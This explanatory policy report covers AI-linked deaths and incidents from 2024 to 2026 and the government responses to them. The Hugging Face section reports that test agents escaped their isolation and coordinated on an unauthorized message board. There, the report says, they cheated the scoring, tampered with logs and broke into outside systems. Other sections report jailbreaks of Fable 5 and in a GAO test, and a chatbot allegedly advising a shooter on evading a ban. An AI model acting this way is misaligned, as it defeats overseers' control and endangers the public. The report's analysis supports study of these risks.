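Fukushima is a useful check because it was included in this report as an example of a halt, not a takeover. In July 2012 a state-backed fund put 1 trillion yen into Tepco, the plant's owner, and took just over half of its voting shares. Tepco could not have paid for compensation and the cleanup on its own, and the Tokyo region depended on its electricity. As with Hatfield, the accident led to a takeover because of the costs that followed. The owner of Three Mile Island also came close to bankruptcy, but it stayed private with help from its banks and higher electricity rates.

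Accident deaths alone did not cause any of these six takeovers, including Tepco's. The United States also did not nationalize the companies or industries involved in thalidomide, Bhopal or the 737 MAX crashes. Military value or financial failure was important in all six takeovers. Most strategic or insolvent companies stay private, but these six cases cannot show how often that happens because they were chosen largely for ending in a takeover. They support only the weaker claim that a government seems to need some reason beyond the deaths to run an industry itself.

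A deadly AI accident could give the government that reason if the damages bankrupted a developer whose service the country could not easily replace. A foreign enemy's attack using a stolen American model might do so faster, though the airport case suggests that Congress could take over security for the models and leave the companies privately owned.

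## Deaths linked to AI from 2024 to 2026 and the policy that followed

The American proposals in 2026 for a government takeover of AI were based on military need or the distribution of wealth, even though dozens of deaths had been linked to AI by then. Most were suicides by people who had confided in a chatbot, or killings by attackers who had consulted one. In both groups a person carried out the final act, so the AI's role is much harder to establish than that of a poisonous medicine or a self-driving car.

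### Suicides of chatbot users

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot that played a fictional character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn her son into an abusive emotional and sexual relationship and had responded badly when he talked about killing himself. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

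Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. In November 2025 other plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides.

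In a later case, Kristie Carrier of New Brunswick filed suit in San Francisco in June 2026. Her daughter Alice had died in Montreal in July 2025, more than a year after first mentioning suicide to ChatGPT. According to Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, the suit alleges that the chatbot at first told Alice to seek help but later reinforced harmful views, and once agreed with her distrust of helplines. As of that month, no court had tested the allegations, and OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment.

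The families have better evidence than most people who blame a product for a death, because they have records of what the chatbot wrote and when. But those records can't establish whether the person would otherwise have lived. Suicide usually has several causes, and some people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With that many users at risk, some would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. A small harmful effect could also kill many of them without anyone being able to identify which deaths it caused.

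### The American response to the suicides

California's SB 243 is the clearest legal result. State senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2025, three months after Garcia's suit and before Adam Raine died, and Governor Newsom signed it in October. Since January 2026 it has required companies that offer companion chatbots to maintain a procedure for responding when users talk about suicide, including referring them to crisis services. The companies must also keep sexually explicit material from users they know to be minors and remind those users every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue.

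On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that this could amount to a complete ban for minors. He had made a similar choice on frontier models, vetoing SB 1047 and later signing the weaker SB 53.

Federal action was weaker. In September 2025, about two weeks after the Raines sued, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm to children. The suit was probably not the only reason, because Reuters had reported in August that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The FTC used its power to gather information, which does not itself let it restrict a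 product. In October 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. Like the other federal bills, it lapses in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it by then.

The strictest limit on minors came from a company, Character.AI, which in November 2025 stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The step was voluntary and reversible, though the company was facing several lawsuits and the threat of legislation.

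Neither SB 243 nor the GUARD Act is a halt in the sense used here. An age limit comes closer than a crisis procedure because it stops some people from using a product, but the company can still develop the model and sell it to adults.

Policy also followed the lawsuits much more closely than the deaths. Sewell Setzer's case became widely known when his mother sued, eight months after he died, and Padilla's bill appeared three months after the suit. Congress had been similarly slow to act on thalidomide until a newspaper reported Kelsey's story.

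### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old shot eight people dead in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Six of the victims were children, five of them students at the local secondary school, according to Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*.

OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its software flagged it, but the employees who reviewed the case chose not to tell the police. The posts included scenarios of gun violence, but OpenAI later said it had found no credible or imminent planning, its standard for a referral (Castanet, *Should the federal government bring in stricter rules about artificial intelligence?*). The shooter used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name (Castanet, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter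 evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*).

OpenAI was also slow to tell the government. Its staff met a provincial official the day after the shooting, in a meeting arranged weeks earlier to discuss a possible Canadian office. They asked for a police contact the next day. The province complained that OpenAI had not told anyone in government that it might have evidence, according to Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026). OpenAI publicly confirmed on February 20 that it had closed the account.

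At first, Canadians blamed OpenAI mainly for its silence. In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had discussed the violence of such an attack with the shooter and advised her on how to avoid a second ban. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* notes that OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment on the article. The provincial government, survivors and witnesses are suing the company for negligence.

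It has not been established that a warning would have led the police to prevent the shooting, or that the chatbot made the shooter more willing or more able to kill. A warning in June 2025 would have reached the police almost eight months before the shooting, and they might not have found grounds to hold her. In April, Culture Minister Marc Miller called the failure "fundamentally a human error". That fairly describes the decision not to call the police, but he said it before the allegations about the chatbot's advice.

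### What Canada did

Four federal ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned that the government would make changes if the company did not make them very quickly. Within days OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, strengthen its rules for contacting the police, and set up a direct line to Canadian law enforcement.

The government then slowed down. At the end of April, Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, wanted to see what information OpenAI provided before regulating, and remarked that "hard cases make bad laws". Ministers had already promised an online harms bill but had not decided whether it would cover chatbots.

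Bill C-34, which Miller introduced on June 10, did cover chatbots. According to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation to make social media services* (2026), chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour and disclose their threshold for reporting a user who intends to harm someone. The disclosure requirement is weaker than a duty to report every credible threat, because it mainly lets the public see what threshold a company has chosen. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have published its threshold in 2025 and still decided not to call the police.

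The bill would bar children under 16 from social media accounts, except on platforms with enough safeguards, but would not bar them from chatbots. Miller explained that chatbots can harm children badly but can also be useful in education, and that they are part of the government's AI strategy (Karadeglija and Lee, 2026, *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots*). The government proposed the bill four months after a shooting that people linked to a chatbot, but the bill's strictest limit applies to social media.

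A company that disobeyed could face an administrative penalty of C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater, and more for an offence, according to Mondaq's *Canada Moves To Regulate Online Safety*. But most of the practical requirements would come in later regulations, and the new regulator would take an expected 18 months to set up. One member of Parliament defended these gaps by claiming that a bill covering every issue would run to 1,500 pages, according to the law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*

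On December 1 the bill was still in a House of Commons committee, where Miller said he was open to reasonable amendments (HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns* (2026)). The opposition there was mainly about censorship and had little to do with chatbots. The bill still had to pass the Commons and the Senate, so its rules for chatbots were not in force almost ten months after the shooting.

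An earlier Canadian bill, C-63, focused mainly on social media. The shooting may have helped bring chatbots into its successor, much as the elixir deaths led to the new-drug clause in 1938. The evidence for the shooting's influence is weaker than for the elixir deaths, because the suicides gave ministers another reason to include chatbots and the new bill's crisis rules cover self-harm as well as violence.

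Officials also used their existing powers, but only to get information. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company challenged the order in October, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, began reviewing OpenAI's practices. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general and then a candidate in a provincial election, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held to account.

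None of these steps interrupted ChatGPT's service. Arizona had suspended Uber's tests after a single death, but in that case Uber's own car hit the victim. Here a person fired the gun, and ChatGPT had no Canadian permit that an official could suspend.

### The Southport Inquiry and the figure of 70 deaths

In July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. In 2026 the second phase of the public inquiry turned to people fixated on violence and the part the internet plays. In November the inquiry heard that AI had assisted attackers in more than 30 cases, involving 11 AI models and over 70 deaths worldwide. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a news aggregator's summary, describes the assistance as "resulting in" the deaths.

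The figure comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, which worded it more carefully. Its July 1 press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), counts more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" and which were "linked to" more than 70 deaths. The November evidence to the inquiry gave the same totals, so it probably repeated the July count.

It is not a count of deaths caused by AI. The organization's director, Adam Hadley, describes each case as "a real plot or attack" in an article quoted in WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026), so some may have killed nobody. A few attacks may account for most of the deaths. The cases involve several countries and at least 11 tools, so no single company, model or government is responsible for the total.

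The AI system's role varies widely between cases. One example before the inquiry was the bombing near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025, in which a conspirator reportedly used ChatGPT and YouTube for research. Another was a stabbing by a 16-year-old at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that the attacker used generative AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for the attack.

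In a third case, a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 and was the only person killed. He had reportedly asked ChatGPT about explosives and the rules on fireworks. The editors of the AI Incident Database included the case but doubted that it met their test, which requires that the harm would not have happened without the AI system. ChatGPT's answers were reportedly general and available from other public sources.

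Some attacks have an even weaker link to AI. A driver killed 14 people in New Orleans on the same day as the Las Vegas explosion, and lists of AI-linked terrorism have included the attack because he had worn smart glasses to scout the street. Tech Against Terrorism's press release does not list the cases in its tracker, but if they include New Orleans, that attack accounts for about a fifth of the total.

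It is even harder to work out what the attackers would have done without AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and that attackers often prefer simple methods because they are dependable. Many of the people in these cases could probably have attacked anyway. But when Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist uses, about a third of the answers gave help beyond what a web search easily finds. This suggests AI could make some attacks deadlier or bring them within reach of less capable people. The test cannot show that any particular attack depended on such help, because it measured only what models answer.

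The number of AI-linked attacks will also rise simply because more people use chatbots. Brian Fishman, who runs strategic risks policy at OpenAI, told the inquiry that he was not surprised that so many cases involved ChatGPT, since it is the most widely used chatbot. He has an interest in that explanation, but it is surely partly true. Investigators will soon find chatbot records in many criminal cases, as they now find search histories.

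OpenAI sent police forces over 200 referrals about credible and imminent attack planning in the third quarter of 2026, roughly two a day. Fishman said the process had improved since Tumbler Ridge, although one quarter's figure is not enough to tell by how much.

A law requiring such referrals would have to set a threshold low enough for the police to hear about cases like Tumbler Ridge, but not so low that they might not be able to cope. YouTube's head of UK public policy told the inquiry that the police would be "inundated" if the company reported all the hate speech it removes, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The inquiry's barrister was openly sceptical. A referral also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. The Southport murderer had been referred three times to Prevent, the British counter-terrorism programme.

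Hadley does not want a halt. His organization says it is not arguing for a ban on open models, which anyone can download and whose safety controls users can remove. It wants developers to test for terrorist misuse before release, and governments to track how the altered models spread. In November 2025, the US House passed the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act by a unanimous voice vote (The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025)). The bill concerns assessment and would not restrict any model.

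This count excludes deaths from military uses of AI. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) links an AI targeting system to more than 175 deaths at a school in Minab. Software generated this entry from a news article, the allegation is unverified, and the OECD does not endorse it. Even if investigators confirmed it, a halt might be unlikely, because the governments with the most control over the system would be the ones using it.

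### The deaths and the responses compared

| Event | Deaths | Strength of the causal evidence | Response | Time to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer, February 2024 | 1 | Chat records; settled without a ruling on cause | California's SB 243; Character.AI's limit on minors | 20 months to SB 243; 21 to the company's limit |
| Adam Raine, April 2025 | 1 | Chat records; OpenAI denies responsibility | FTC inquiry; added pressure for SB 243 and the GUARD Act | 5 months to the inquiry; 6 to SB 243 |
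| Alice Carrier, July 2025 | 1 | Chat records in a suit not yet tested in court | Lawsuit; no separate law | 11 months to the suit |
| Las Vegas explosion, January 2025 | 1, the attacker | Weak; similar information was available elsewhere | No AI restriction known | None |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | 8, plus the attacker | Strong that OpenAI had flagged the account; unproven that a warning or a safer chatbot would have prevented the shooting | OpenAI's promises; Bill C-34 | About 2 weeks to the promises; 4 months to the bill, not yet law |
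| Tech Against Terrorism's tracker, to July 2026 | More than 70 in over 30 cases | Varies by case; no estimate of deaths that AI caused | Evidence to the Southport Inquiry | 4 months to the hearing |

The rows overlap because several deaths contributed to the same measures and the tracker may include the Tumbler Ridge and Las Vegas cases. None of the responses is a halt, licensing or nationalization.

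### Why individual children moved legislators more than a larger total

A handful of teenagers' deaths contributed to a state law, a federal inquiry and a bill in Congress, while the total of 70 deaths has so far led mainly to testimony. One possible explanation is the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to help one named person than a group described by a number. The average effect across experiments is small, though, and most of them measured donations, which may be a poor guide to how legislators vote.

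Parents made the harm hard to ignore. Megan Garcia and the father of Adam Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. In Ottawa, Robyn Young, whose daughter Jorja had died by suicide in April 2026, asked members of Parliament how many more children had to die before they passed Bill C-34 (HeadTopics' *Children First Canada Urges MPs to Strengthen Bill C-34* (2026)). Two days later, a paediatrician, Charlotte Moore Hepburn, told the committee that chatbots had given detailed advice on overdoses, as CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reports. But Young's daughter and most of the other children in that debate were harmed on social media, so their cases alone cannot explain the bill's chatbot rules.

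Other explanations are less emotional. Each family could bring a court the records of one product made by one company, whereas nobody can sue or regulate over a worldwide total. Rules for minors affect only some of a company's customers, and some politicians in both American parties want them. Tech Against Terrorism published its figure in July 2026, almost two years after Garcia sued, so legislators have had much less time to respond to it.

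Tumbler Ridge combined many of the conditions that should favour action. Six children died on one day in one town, and the company admitted that it had closed the killer's account. Ministers reacted within two weeks, faster than American officials did after either Setzer's or Raine's death. But the bill that followed was no stricter on chatbots than California's law. Identifiable child victims seem to make a response quicker or more likely, but not much stronger.

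The families' demands may be part of the reason, because a government could meet all of them and leave every frontier model on the market. Carrier wants ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm and OpenAI to submit to independent safety audits. Young told members of Parliament that she wanted platforms to answer for their content and algorithms and was not seeking a ban on social media.

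## AI events without deaths from 2024 to 2026 and the policy that followed

A report about a flaw in one model's safeguards led the US Commerce Department to put Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under export controls on June 12, 2026, and by midnight no customer could use either model. Nobody had died, and Anthropic said it had heard of no harm from the flaw. Dozens of deaths linked to AI had not led to a halt by the end of that year. The order is the strongest counterexample to the view that a government will not restrain AI until many people are dead, though how much it proves depends on what kind of halt it was and why officials ordered it.

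### From a jailbreak to a shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic believed that only the most skilled human experts could match the model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners who defend computer systems. In Fable 5, the public version, smaller AI systems called classifiers checked conversations and blocked requests that might help a cyberattack. Researchers call a technique that gets past such safeguards a jailbreak.

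According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government heard about their report. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter directing Anthropic to suspend access to the model arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

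The legal power came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately, without the usual public consultation, that it needs a license to export a particular item. Just Security notes that the department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the June order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

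Lutnick's letter required a license to send the models abroad or release them to foreign nationals inside the United States. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees, except lawful permanent residents.

Americans could legally keep using Fable 5. But the order took effect at once, violations would bring penalties, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many people also reached the model through their employer's software, which passed on requests automatically. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, and that a chatbot has none. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Officials may have been content with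 this, as one told Axios' *Scoop* that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks.

On paper, then, the letter was licensing, but in practice it was a worldwide halt.

### A weak legal case that nobody had to test

The legal case for the order was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. More fundamentally, the rule about foreigners inside the country covers the "release" of technology, and someone who types a question to Fable 5 never receives the model's weights or code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

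Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, which is called distillation. But Commerce's own rules do not count potential access to a technology as a release of it. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority at least plausible, because some of the model's answers might be controlled technology. He also notes that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover such use.

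A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so it probably never had to defend its reading of the law in court. The order still worked because Anthropic complied the same evening, though it disputed the facts. Germany's shutdown of its oldest reactors in 2011 followed a similar course. An official who wants a short halt can use a legal power that might not survive an appeal, as long as the company complies for a few weeks.

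### What Anthropic conceded

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic's technical concession was small. It trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes this single filter as the fix that ended the standoff. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic also says that Commerce's own testing center examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If that is accurate,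 it is hard to reconcile with the government's decision to stop the model because of the old safeguards.

Anthropic's political concessions were larger. In his letter withdrawing the controls, quoted by The Indian Express (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for these two models and future ones, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research.

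The company began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion, since, according to Anthropic, many weaker models could do the same things. Governments have not agreed on any such scale, so the next order could again depend on which report happens to reach a worried official.

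### The delay of GPT-5.6

Later that June the government restricted another company's model without issuing an order. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. According to Quartz (2026), it gave access to about 20 partners at first, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving them customer by customer.

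No accident or attack preceded this request. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before wider release. The order explicitly avoided licensing, as Sacks had wanted. The scheme did not yet exist at the time of the request, so officials and OpenAI improvised.

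OpenAI called its decision voluntary and said that this kind of government access should not become the long-term default. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reports that Altman accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". It is unclear how voluntary the decision was, since Tom's Hardware's sources said that Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against releasing the model without approval. Altman had good reason to take the warning seriously because Lutnick had just shut down a competitor's best models.

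*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, calling the emerging practice "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". That description is slightly too strong for GPT-5.6, because no rule barred OpenAI from releasing it. The American arrangement was closer to Britain's voluntary clearance of new drugs after thalidomide, but it lacked the British scheme's standing expert committee and had no published criteria or way to appeal.

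### Sexualized images made with Grok

Three foreign governments had already blocked a chatbot that year over a different harm. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. Around New Year 2026, X users began replying to photographs of women with requests that Grok undress them, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly, including some of children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January, and the Philippines soon followed. All three restored access within weeks, after the company promised better safeguards.

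These blocks were halts, but each applied in only one country, and the governments gave up little by imposing them because none of the three depended on Grok. Italy's privacy regulator had done much the same in January 2025, when it blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over its handling of personal data. The harm was also about as easy to trace to Grok as it could be, because Grok posted many of the pictures from its own account.

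The European Union was slower but passed a lasting ban. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act, mainly to simplify the law and postpone some duties. After the scandal, legislators added to these amendments a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. The U.S. Congress had likewise added the new-drug clause of 1938 to a pending bill.

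The same amendments postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, giving much of the industry more time to comply. The new ban covers a use that almost nobody defends. It halts "nudification" apps, but it is closer to a safety rule for frontier models, because their developers can probably comply by blocking such requests and keep the models on the market.

### Local costs of data centers

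The most widespread American AI restrictions of 2026 applied to data centers. People who live near them complain about electricity bills, water use, noise and land. New York and Texas, whose governments often disagree, each paused some data-center construction during the year. In November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. The firm also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll combined the two subjects, so its results don't show how many of these voters feared losing control of AI and how many were angry about their power bills.

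Pausing data center construction does not halt AI development. A developer can keep training models in its existing data centers, build the next one in another state, or rent computing power abroad. These pauses also do not give officials any authority over models. If most states adopted them, they could slow the growth of computing power, and so perhaps the pace of AI development, but developers would have many chances to move projects elsewhere before then.

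The local campaigns may matter more for who gets elected. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposing a local data center and also called for a pause on AI development. If other candidates win with both positions, more members of Congress would already want a halt when a disaster happened, though one win is weak evidence that others will follow.

### The attack on Hugging Face

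In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with their safeguards reduced for the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and code. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

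OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, to investigate the behavior of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been using an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which the investigators thought was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

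OpenAI first disclosed its part in the attack on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Fortune (2026) reports that the outside investigators could not examine that failure in full because OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13.

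The attack fits the definition of a warning shot unusually well. The known damage was limited, but the agents cooperated without permission and hid what they were doing, as researchers who worry about losing control of AI had predicted. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI was not the only company with incidents. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, and it reported a fourth incident in September. Meta also disclosed incidents.

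The cause was also undisputed, unlike in the chatbot suicides, because OpenAI admitted that its own models had carried out the attack. The attack therefore tests whether a well-documented warning shot without deaths can lead to a binding restriction.

### Pauses by the companies, bills in Congress

The developers were the first to stop any work. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' cyberattack skills and some of its riskier training. After another OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions on September 20, OpenAI paused most tool-using work with its most capable models, and the press reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These pauses probably slowed the companies more than any law passed that year, but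 each company chose what to pause and when to start again.

Work on the FRONTIER Act began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on July 23, two days after the disclosure, but it came out of a 269-page draft that they had published on June 4, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. They had split up the draft because a single bill might have gone to eight committees.

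The attack more clearly influenced other bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, and Trahan has a similar bill. Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would direct a federal standards agency to write security standards for organizations that use agents. These liability and standards proposals would not let an official stop a model.

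In mid-September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to act on "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur", as FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports. They objected that OpenAI had been unaware of the attack for roughly a week. Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Johnson instead canceled that Thursday's votes, so the recess began a day early.

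Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI on September 10, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that lawmakers were reacting both to the attack and to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned that week over safety.

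At his subcommittee's hearing on September 30, Hawley wanted companies to pay for the harm their agents cause, and METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about models and incidents. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Neither proposal would have given any official the power to stop a model.

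### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

On September 14, Trump posted that fears about AI were a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he signed an accord with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee safety.

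The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied at Hawley's hearing that a company could choose to stop being morally bound. Blumenthal was right that the accord can't be enforced, but it still shows that the pressure had affected Trump. In two weeks he went from calling the danger a hoax to signing a document about managing it, though he still opposed a law.

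That obstacle remains after the November elections, because the new Democratic majorities cannot override a veto on their own. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future incidents quickly and advise Congress on its response.

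By December Congress had passed none of these bills. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may advance a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The revision would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. A Democratic House could pass it without Obernolte, but losing the Republican co-author would make the bill harder to enact under Trump.

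### The GAO's test of four chatbots

On November 18 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, published a covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In the spring, its investigators had tried to get each chatbot to help plan an attack that would cause mass casualties or damage the power grid. All four refused at first, but the investigators got past each one's safeguards in less than 12 hours and judged the resulting plans largely viable, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

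The test was limited because the investigators used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and ran too few trials to draw statistical conclusions or compare companies. The GAO also did not compare the chatbots' help with what an attacker could have found without them. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions errors in the material, including roads in the wrong place. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), OpenAI replied that the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that its newer models were safer.

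Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the test, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January. She promised that one of its first hearings would cover AI and that it would make legislation a priority. No agency stopped any of the four chatbots, although in June a single demonstration that someone could get past one model's safeguards had led to that model's removal from the market.

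### Why officials stopped Fable 5 and not OpenAI's agents

| Event | Harm | Government response | Power used | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of Fable 5, June 2026 | None known | Halt on two models | Existing export law | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | None | Limited release at the government's request | None | Weeks, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Grok images, from January 2026 | Sexual images of real people, including children | National blocks; EU ban on such systems | Existing powers; amendment to a law | Weeks for the blocks; the ban is permanent |
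| Data centers, 2026 | Local costs | Construction pauses; ballot measures | State and local | Varies |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Break-ins at Hugging Face and other outside systems | Bills, hearings, voluntary accord | None | No halt |
| GAO test, November 2026 | None | Hearing planned for 2027 | None | No halt |

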